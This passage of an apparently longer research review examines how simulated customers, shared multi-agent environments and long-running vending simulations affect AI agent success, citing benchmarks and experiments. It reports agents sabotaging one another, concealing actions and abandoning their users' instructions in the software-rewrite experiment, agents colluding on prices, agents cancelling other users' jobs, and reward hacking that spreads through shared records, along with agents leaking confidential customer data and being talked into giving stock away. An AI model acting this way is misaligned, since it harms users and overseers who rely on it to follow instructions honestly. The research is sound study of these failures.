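| Waiting | Moves straight to the next check | Has to wait for the customer to act and reply | The agent gives several instructions at once, and the customer will only follow one at a time |
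| Noticing | Sees the result of every action | Knows only what the customer reports | The agent assumes that a completed step has fixed the phone |

When the agent worked alone, it saw on one status screen that airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid. The simulated customer opened the same screen but reported only that airplane mode was on and there was no signal, because the agent had asked about nothing else. The agent discovered the SIM card fault later by asking about the card separately. If it had stopped once airplane mode was off, it would have failed a task it could do alone.

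Performance also depended on the simulated customer's persona. Agents tended to do better with a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who shares information only when asked and worries that restarting the phone will delete family photos. Oddly, they did no better with customers who had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

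### Requests that arrive in pieces

A person can make a task harder just by leaving out details. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce tested this with 19 kinds of office task, such as sending a support case to the right team or finding an invalid product combination in a price quote. In one setting, the agent received the whole request at once. In the other, a simulated user gave the details gradually, and the agent had to ask for what was missing.

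The paper's headline result is a fall from 58% to 35%, but these two figures come from different simulated companies. The first company sells to consumers and the second to other businesses. Comparing each company with itself gives these average scores:

| Model | Selling to businesses | Selling to consumers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 → 35.1 (−19.0) | 58.3 → 30.0 (−28.3) |
| o1 | 47.5 → 32.5 (−15.0) | 49.5 → 30.4 (−19.1) |
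| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 → 30.1 (−11.8) | 46.7 → 23.4 (−23.3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.1 → 26.9 (−6.2) | 36.5 → 23.4 (−13.1) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 → 23.7 (−8.9) | 37.5 → 14.9 (−22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7 → 21.0 (−7.7) | 26.5 → 20.0 (−6.5) |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 → 19.7 (−7.0) | 29.2 → 18.3 (−10.9) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2 → 16.3 (−8.9) | 24.9 → 15.1 (−9.8) |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 → 19.3 (−2.0) | 18.6 → 15.8 (−2.8) |

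All nine models did worse at both companies. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations and found that the agent had not obtained all the information it needed in nine of them. The simulated user caused the failure in only one, by giving irrelevant information. The better models also tended to ask more questions.

Scores fell most on the tasks that were easiest with a complete request. At the consumer company, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for carrying out set procedures fell from 90% to 40%, which multiplies the odds of failure by more than 13. Its score for checking compliance with company policy fell from 42% to 26%, which doubles them. This is the opposite of what the joint claim predicts, but it is weak evidence because the two groups of tasks differ in kind and the agent's own scores are a poor measure of difficulty. A set procedure may be easy to follow when the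 agent has every detail but almost impossible when one is missing.

Some simulated customers asked for things the agent should have refused, such as other customers' phone numbers or order details. Without instructions to protect confidential information, the agents refused almost none of these requests. With such an instruction, GPT-4o refused 34% of them when they came in a single message but only 27% in a conversation, and none of the nine models refused more often in conversation. The leaks harmed no one because the customers are fictional, but an agent with this weakness could do real harm while pleasing the person it is talking to.

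A long conversation isn't harmful in itself. *ChainWorld* (2026) linked separate desktop-computer tasks into chains and compared giving agents all the instructions at the start with giving them one task at a time. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains when the instructions came one task at a time, although part of the gain may come from how the test allotted steps to each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no gain. Giving an agent clear, complete tasks one by one can evidently help, but giving it the details of a single task in pieces leaves it to act, or guess, on incomplete information.

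### Newer models

On the phone-support tasks, the gap has closed for the best models. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* puts the top score at 99.1%, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Removing the customer could add at most about one point to either score. But the tasks have been public since June 2025, so some of the improvement may come from practice on this kind of repair rather than greater skill with customers in general.

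CRMArena-Pro offers no such evidence of progress, as its 2026 journal version still reports the fall from 58% to 35%. Related research shows that newer models also lose accuracy when a request is spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared such requests with the same requests fully specified at the start. When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards, the loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost just 10 to 20%. Many of these tasks involve chatting rather than acting through tools, so they show a weakness in the underlying models more than in complete agents.

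Training can remove much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to give the same answers in conversation as they gave to complete requests, and to wait until they had enough information before answering. This largely closed the gap. An agent's trouble with vague customers therefore comes partly from a lack of training, which may also explain the poor results on METR's judgement tasks.

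Agents have even more trouble with customers who speak than with customers who type. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, voice agents completed 31 to 51% of customer-service tasks with clean audio, but 26 to 38% when the caller had an accent, interrupted, or phoned from a noisy place. A single misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the agent from confirming the caller's identity, and every later step then failed. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent had reached 67% by April, up from 30% the previous August, while the best text agents stood at about 85%.

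Customers aren't always the main obstacle, though. τ³-Bench includes banking requests whose rules are scattered over 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of them, and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Many of the remaining failures probably come from misunderstanding the rules or carrying them out incorrectly, which is closer to task difficulty than to environmental complexity.

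### What people leave unsaid

Agents can also misread people without having a conversation. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, created a fictional online shop for computer parts and gave agents 150 customer-support tasks written by people with experience of the work. Each task came as one message, and the agent worked alone with the shop's records. The best agent, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

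Ritchie and colleagues sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts, and common-sense reasoning. Weak models mostly failed at the first two. When asked to find customers in the "gold" loyalty tier who had urgent support tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Strong models had largely mastered tool use and planning, and failed mainly at inferring what people had implied.

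In one task, the agent had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". One parent wrote that a child had used their card without permission, the package had arrived, and they wanted a refund. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but didn't flag it, although a customer who has received a package and wants the money back is obviously making a return. In another task, a customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 tried to change the account name, but she was almost certainly just saying who she was.

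A support worker could probably work out what either message meant in seconds, so these inferences would count as very easy if measured by human completion time. That supports the view that time alone misses an important source of failure. But Ritchie and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with every implication spelled out, so we can't tell how much of the 40% failure rate was due to the implications. They also ranked the causes of failure by reading transcripts and did not publish counts. Weak models may misread people just as often, but fail before the misreading affects the result. As models get better with tools, misunderstandings can then make up a growing share of failures even while their number falls.

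The second example also shows how a live customer can help. The sentence about the account name is ambiguous, and an agent able to ask Sarah Kim what she meant could easily have avoided the mistake.

### Real customers and simulated ones

Simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Their mistakes count against the agent, as the reviews of τ²-bench conversations showed, but they may also be more patient and forthcoming than real people.

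Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that an agent usually did better with simulated customers than with real people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did.

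Differences in the transcripts may explain this. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked, and they complained less when things went wrong. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The human participants were also playing a part, with no money at stake, so actual customers may behave differently from both groups.

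An agent's score can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. On the phone-support tasks, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think scored 65.1 with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3 with GPT-5.1, according to Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*. That 27-point difference is larger than either drop that Barres and colleagues measured with GPT-4.1 as the customer. When GPT-5.1 was the agent, it scored about 81 with either customer. The direction of the effect in τ²-bench is fairly convincing, but its size may depend partly on the particular pairing of agent and customer.

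In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers understated GPT-4o's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They chose 18 retail tasks on which it had averaged 50% with a simulated customer, and it scored 45% with people in the United States. On the tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of people. Some of that difference would appear with any customer, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task that it sometimes completes. There were only three tasks that it had passed 60% of the time in simulation, and on those its success rate fell to 39% with people.

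The scoring is doubtful too. τ-bench passes an agent only if the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as the task's designers intended. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check and about 67% of those that passed. Neither measure fully captures whether the agent did its job. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss an error in their order, and the check gives no separate credit for correctly refusing a forbidden request.

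Neither study included a version without a customer, so we don't know how much better GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 would have done working alone. But Seshadri and colleagues showed that the same agent can do much worse with some people than with others on the same tasks. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was 19 percentage points, although one of those groups had only 22 participants. Simulated customers also predicted the agent's results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a company that tests its agent only in simulation could easily overlook the customers it serves worst.

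## What goes wrong when several agents share an environment?

Agents that share an environment usually achieve less together than one agent acting for everyone, even when each request is easy. They wait for one another, miss messages and copy bad choices. Newer models have overcome some of these problems, though, and large groups work well when a job can be split into independent pieces.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

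Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closest to a controlled test. They served the same groups of users either with a single agent, the coordinator, that handled everyone's requests, or with a separate agent for each user, where the agents could message one another. The users in the 77 scenarios compete for something scarce, but current models can handle each request on its own, so the results should reflect coordination rather than skill at the tasks.

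In this table, the coordinator's result comes before the team's.

| Environment | What the users share | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | An overnight allowance too small for all their jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% → 30% | 32% → 12% |
| Merge queue | Limited time to test code changes before a release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% → 81% | 93% → 78% |
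| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% → 70.5% | 74.2% → 65.3% |
| Personal assistant | A group food order or booking | One user's special request honoured | roughly halved | roughly halved |

Agents that couldn't message each other did even worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

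The users and their competing wishes were the same in both arrangements, so the experiment measures how much performance drops when information and decisions are split among several agents, not the effect of adding users. In the formula from the first section, this drop is an estimate of c, the effect of the environment on easy tasks, for one kind of complexity.

A coordinator is often not a realistic alternative, since strangers booking at the same clinic wouldn't normally share an assistant. It isn't ideal either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers implicitly optimise most systems to satisfy one dominant user, and Sonnet 5's coordinator got only 32% of the possible value from the shared budget.

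Paliskara and colleagues turned 74 of the scenarios into a benchmark, MAMUBench. Running it once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process), so few other groups will be able to afford to repeat the work.

### Agents that wait and agents that rush

When agents shared a budget, many did nothing. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Larger teams also scored lower, which Paliskara and colleagues link to low participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished.

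Other agents did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did it about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed up budget for more valuable jobs. Whether the agent failed therefore depends on whether we count the outcome for the group or for the user who lost work they were counting on.

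In the personal-assistant environment, agents often placed the order too early. One user's request (for only a side dish, for example) was sent to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99% of the runs that ended in an order, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67% of them. Even with the request in view, agents honoured it only 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% without it.

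The clinic scenarios show what happens when an agent has only some of the facts. In half the scenarios, one call supplied all the facts that made a patient's case urgent. In the other half, those facts arrived over two to five calls, and in the team version a different agent handled each call. The table shows the success rates of the coordinator and the team, and how much using a team multiplied the odds of failure.

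| Model | All facts in one call | Odds of failure multiplied by | Facts spread over several calls | Odds of failure multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% → 71.1% | 2.0 | 84.6% → 70.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% → 85.2% | 1.4 | 59.6% → 44.8% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% → 92.8% | 2.3 | 92.6% → 56.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% → 89.6% | 1.0 | 70.2% → 44.9% | 2.9 |
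| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1% → 82.5% | 2.5 | 76.3% → 67.9% | 1.5 |

For four of the five models, splitting the work did more damage when the facts were scattered. Hidden information and additional agents can evidently worsen each other's effects. Both are parts of the environment, so this doesn't support the joint claim.

In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team got wrong, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action but still didn't book an appointment in time, so missing facts don't explain every failure. Opus 5 tended to choose a later day rather than move a routine patient, while Sonnet 5 more often offered a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Direct messaging improved results only for GPT-5.6 Terra. With every other model, agents did at least as well when they had only the clinic's shared notes and calendar.

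### Different fixes for different failures

Paliskara and colleagues found a fix for each environment, but none that worked everywhere. With the shared budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the Claude teams' scores. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, though teams of sixteen did not. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, as long as their instructions listed the changes in order of priority.

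Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference in the personal-assistant runs. When Opus 5's failed runwere rerun, 47.4% succeeded with this restriction and 45.5% succeeded with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

In the clinic, three instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's. The instructions were to give urgent patients a same-day visit rather than an alternative, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The improvement shows that the agents already had the skills to do the job and that their default habits were causing failures. Both results are better than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

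### Building on other agents' work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents depended on one another to different degrees. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in shared code. Agents that edit the same file at the same time can easily make incompatible changes. The number of pairs that could clash this way rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

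The share of proposed changes that were merged into the main code fell as swarms grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

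Making one agent the CEO changed little, whereas team leads did make a difference in the budget experiment. All the games were bad, whichever model built them, which Anthropic attributed to the models' poor taste. A single agent would probably have had the same problem, so the experiment is better evidence about merging code than about whether a swarm makes a worse product.

Agents did much better when they didn't need each other's work. In a search for security flaws, for example, an agent that overlooks one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and instructions to review one another's findings. Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its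 finds were outside the areas the independent agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 finds in common, so using both would be worthwhile.

### Many agents making the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which can turn a small mistake into a large one. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to build something impressive, more than half made an image-rendering program or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

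The average failure rate doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. If they choose independently, the chance that ten or more make it is about one in a million. If they always choose alike, there is a 5% chance that all 30 make it. The expected number of mistakes is 1.5 in both cases, but a business that can absorb one or two mistakes at a time might not survive 30 at once.

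When agents had to share a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get their jobs through by sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117. A test of a single agent would probably miss this, because frequent requests cause little trouble when no other agent is sending them.

Similar agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic gave three to eight agents identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its profit as a seller. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. Each agent served its own company well, but this coordination would have harmed customers, who had no agent in the game.

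Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, because agents will have different information and come from different developers. Its experiments used only Claude models.

### Facts that no single agent holds

Groups can also reach the wrong answer when the right one depends on combining what each member knows. For example, four agents choosing between two job candidates might all know why Anna looks better, while each knows a different fact that favours Ben. The group will choose Ben only if its members mention their own facts and take the others' seriously.

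Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions like this in hiring, investment and property buying, with 400 runs per model. Most of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5, but in 17 to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so for most models the shared facts misled the groups and discussion didn't correct the error.

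The decision must have been easy, since a single agent with all the information almost always got it right. The agent in CRMArena-Pro had to get missing details from a user, but here each agent also had to recognise that it had information the others lacked.

Trusting other agents more wouldn't solve this, because some of them may be wrong or lying. An agent that believed every message would share information well but would be easy to deceive. In another experiment, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to make about 85% of the routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

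### Incompatible instructions

When users want incompatible things, better communication can't satisfy them all. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without initially telling them about one another. Each model did this in 120 runs of up to four hours.

Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began sabotaging them. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the system and disguised their actions. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce.

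Things can go wrong even in runs that end in a truce. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes made peace only after winning by force. More capable models could also take forceful action sooner. In runs that ended well, the agents often apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to step in.

Mythos 5 agents sometimes settled the matter with a contest over which version of the software performed best. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem fair to the others but probably favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions. This avoided further damage, but those users hadn't agreed to let a contest decide.

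The experiment has no version where one agent receives all three instructions. Such an agent could probably see the contradiction at once and ask about it, but without that comparison we can't say how much of the sabotage came from having several agents. The result is still hard to attribute to task difficulty, because translating software into another language doesn't in itself give an agent a reason to lock anyone out.

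### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from its teammates' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test or report the task.

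When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, which could exaggerate that difference. But the effect was also large when Vaid controlled what the record contained. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. Including a single accepted cheat raised those rates to 96%, 58% and 86%.

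Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who saw an empty record but not that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents how the system graded work could therefore be enough to make them cheat, while having teammates alone was not.

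Rejecting cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. The point at which an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test mattered more, with 20% of agents cheating if the warning came before the system labelled the cheat as accepted and 82% if it came after.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a different problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't spread through every network that contains a cheater.

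The rate of cheating changed enormously while the difficulty of the problem stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the environment affects whether agents follow rules. But the effect may come from the record of earlier cheating rather than the presence of other agents. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A lone agent working in a codebase full of old shortcuts might copy them too.

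The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference between developers isn't necessarily fixed.

### Teams with a shared goal

Agents can struggle to coordinate even when they share a goal. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. In one task, miners must supply ore and coal to a smelter, who makes iron bars for the smiths. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52% of the 100 main tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45%, GPT-5 Mini with 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B with 20%. All four are small or older models. On the tasks that required the tightest coordination, the four models averaged 12%.

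These scores don't show how much harm teamwork does, because Shu and colleagues designed the tasks so that no agent could complete them alone. They also found that less than a third of the actions of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, contributed to success, but their measure counts every action in a failed task as wasted. Dividing the average of 0.320 by the model's 52% success rate suggests that about 62% of its actions were useful in the tasks it completed.

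Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier account of team failures, called MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They read records of more than 200 tasks performed by seven systems and identified 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 42% | Ignoring the task's requirements; repeating steps |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
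| Checking the work | 21% | Stopping too early; failing to verify the result |

Most of these failures were of kinds that a single agent could also commit. The systems used GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, which are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that their agents also shared a workspace and had a common controller. Agents that act for different people and keep private information can fail in further ways. For instance, one may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

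The benefit of using several agents depends mainly on how well the work divides. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (2026), a review of benchmarks, reports that using several agents improved results by 90% on a test of broad web searching, while single agents did better on a standard coding test. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

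Some of the gains from teams of agents may come from using more computing power. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent with the same computing budget as a team almost always performed best or tied for best. The researchers, who tested older models on reasoning problems, suggest that information gets lost whenever one agent hands work to another.

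The Decoder also describes a rule of thumb from a study of team designs: if one agent already solves more than 45% of a task, adding others usually isn't worthwhile. Teams therefore help most where a single agent does badly, which is roughly the opposite of what the joint claim would predict. But a team that a developer assembles for a difficult job differs from a group of other people's agents that happen to share an environment.

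Paliskara and colleagues note that a large number of agents worked together to produce OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared a goal and a computer could check their proof, so they did not have the conflicts that arise between agents acting for different people.

### A lasting effect or a skill not yet learned?

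Models can probably learn to avoid much of this trouble. Mythos 5 was far better than the other Claude models at combining scattered facts and making truces, and Sonnet 5 could share code in a way Opus 4.6 could not. Training aimed at these problems may also help. In another study, Anthropic found that simulated consultancies and software teams reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. According to *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a summary of that study, the ethical gap was much smaller for Opus 4.5, which had received training in agent safety, than for Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.

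General ability isn't enough, though. In the clinic, when one call supplied all the facts, using a team lowered Opus 5's score by about 12 percentage points but Sonnet 5's by only 3.5. Anthropic sees no sign that these failures are permanent or that they will fix themselves. Cemri and colleagues suspected in 2025 that better models would not be enough and that teams would need better organisation. The clinic instructions and the block on early orders support this view, since both greatly improved results without changing the model.

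There is also a limit to what a team can gain from skill, because a single agent that has all the information and can take every action could in principle work out each member's move itself. A team might work faster or handle more material than one agent can, but dividing the information among its members doesn't in itself improve its decisions. Good communication can at most make those decisions as good as the single agent's.

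Testing agents one at a time may also remain unreliable, even as the agents improve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups, and that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. The job queue is a simple example, because a habit that is harmless in one agent halted the whole system.

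Of the problems that arise when agents share an environment, competition seems the least likely to disappear as models improve. In *Agent Island*, a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, agents play against others that adapt, and only one can win. A better model can beat today's leader, but its opponents will improve too. If three users each ask their own agent to rewrite the same software in a different language, the agents can't all succeed, however skilled they become.

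## Do open-ended and changing environments defeat agents whose single steps are easy?

In changing environments, agents often fail at steps they can do in isolation. They misread what has happened, build on the mistake and rarely recover. But engineers can prevent many of these failures by changing the tools without changing the agent, and newer models do far better at running a simulated vending business, a task at which earlier models failed.

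### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the *Vending-Bench* test to be long without being hard. They founded Andon Labs, which tests agents on running businesses. In their simulation, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders products by email and sets prices. A second agent acts as an on-site worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, the weather, the season and the choice of products.

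A person could write an order or refill a slot in minutes. But a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, and money spent on drinks that don't sell can't be used to stock more popular ones. The goal is less open than a real owner's because the score is the agent's net worth at the end. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how agents cope with change and hidden information over a long period.

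Each model had five runs, and one person had a single attempt.

| Operator | Average net worth | Net worth in the worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person | $844 | only one run | still selling at the end (day 67) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

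Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

Most breakdowns began when the agent acted as if goods had arrived by the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, although they could come later that day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error because the goods had not arrived. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead treated the business as failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku checked for a delivery once, just before it arrived, and then threatened the supplier with legal action, eventually giving it one second to respond. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them.

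Errors can compound and do more damage over a long run, but many of these agents broke down early. Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average, and Sonnet's shortest run ended after about 18 days. Their main weakness was that they couldn't recover from a small misunderstanding, and a short test may never require them to.

Backlund and Petersson also considered whether agents broke down because they ran out of memory. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could keep notes. Across nine models, they found only a weak correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped (r = 0.167). Without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.8. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full memories cause breakdowns, since a model that gets through the days quickly will reach both points on a later date. Better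 evidence against the memory explanation is that Sonnet kept selling for 51 days on average after its memory was full, and that GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory.

### Real shops and persuasive customers

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a real shop in a San Francisco office, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The agent in this experiment, Project Vend, was a version of Claude named Claudius. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who could message Claudius and soon found they could easily talk it into discounts. It gave some products away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. By Anthropic's account, the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month.

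In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper agent better tools for tracking customers and stock, and added another agent as chief executive. Anthropic also made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave more credit to fixed procedures, such as these lookups, than to the chief executive, which approved most requests for leniency.

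A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went much worse. The agent started with $1,000 and again had a second agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Journalists persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, partly by accusing it of breaking a made-up rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and then demanding that it stop charging. When the chief executive restored the prices, the journalists used forged board documents to get them removed again.

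The newsroom losses came mainly from persuasion. Keeping a price above zero takes no skill, and the agent didn't need a long run to get it wrong. In the original simulation, a formula determined how customers behaved, so they could not persuade the agent, and the losses came from misread events and poor recovery. The first phase of Project Vend had both problems. For example, without any persuasion, the agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

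We can't measure each cause's effect in dollars, because no one has run the same shop with and without customers who bargain. The journalists were also trying to break the agent, which most customers don't do. But the newsroom trial shows that a shop owner can learn little about the risk from a simulation without persuasive people.

### How newer models do

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. The new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is now the final cash balance. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. An agent that gave up after a few weeks could hardly have earned that much, so the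 breakdowns of early 2025 have probably become rare among the best models.

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year without competitors. Competition pushes prices down, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests the best models could still get much better at negotiating and choosing stock. These business skills fit under task difficulty at least as well as under environmental complexity.

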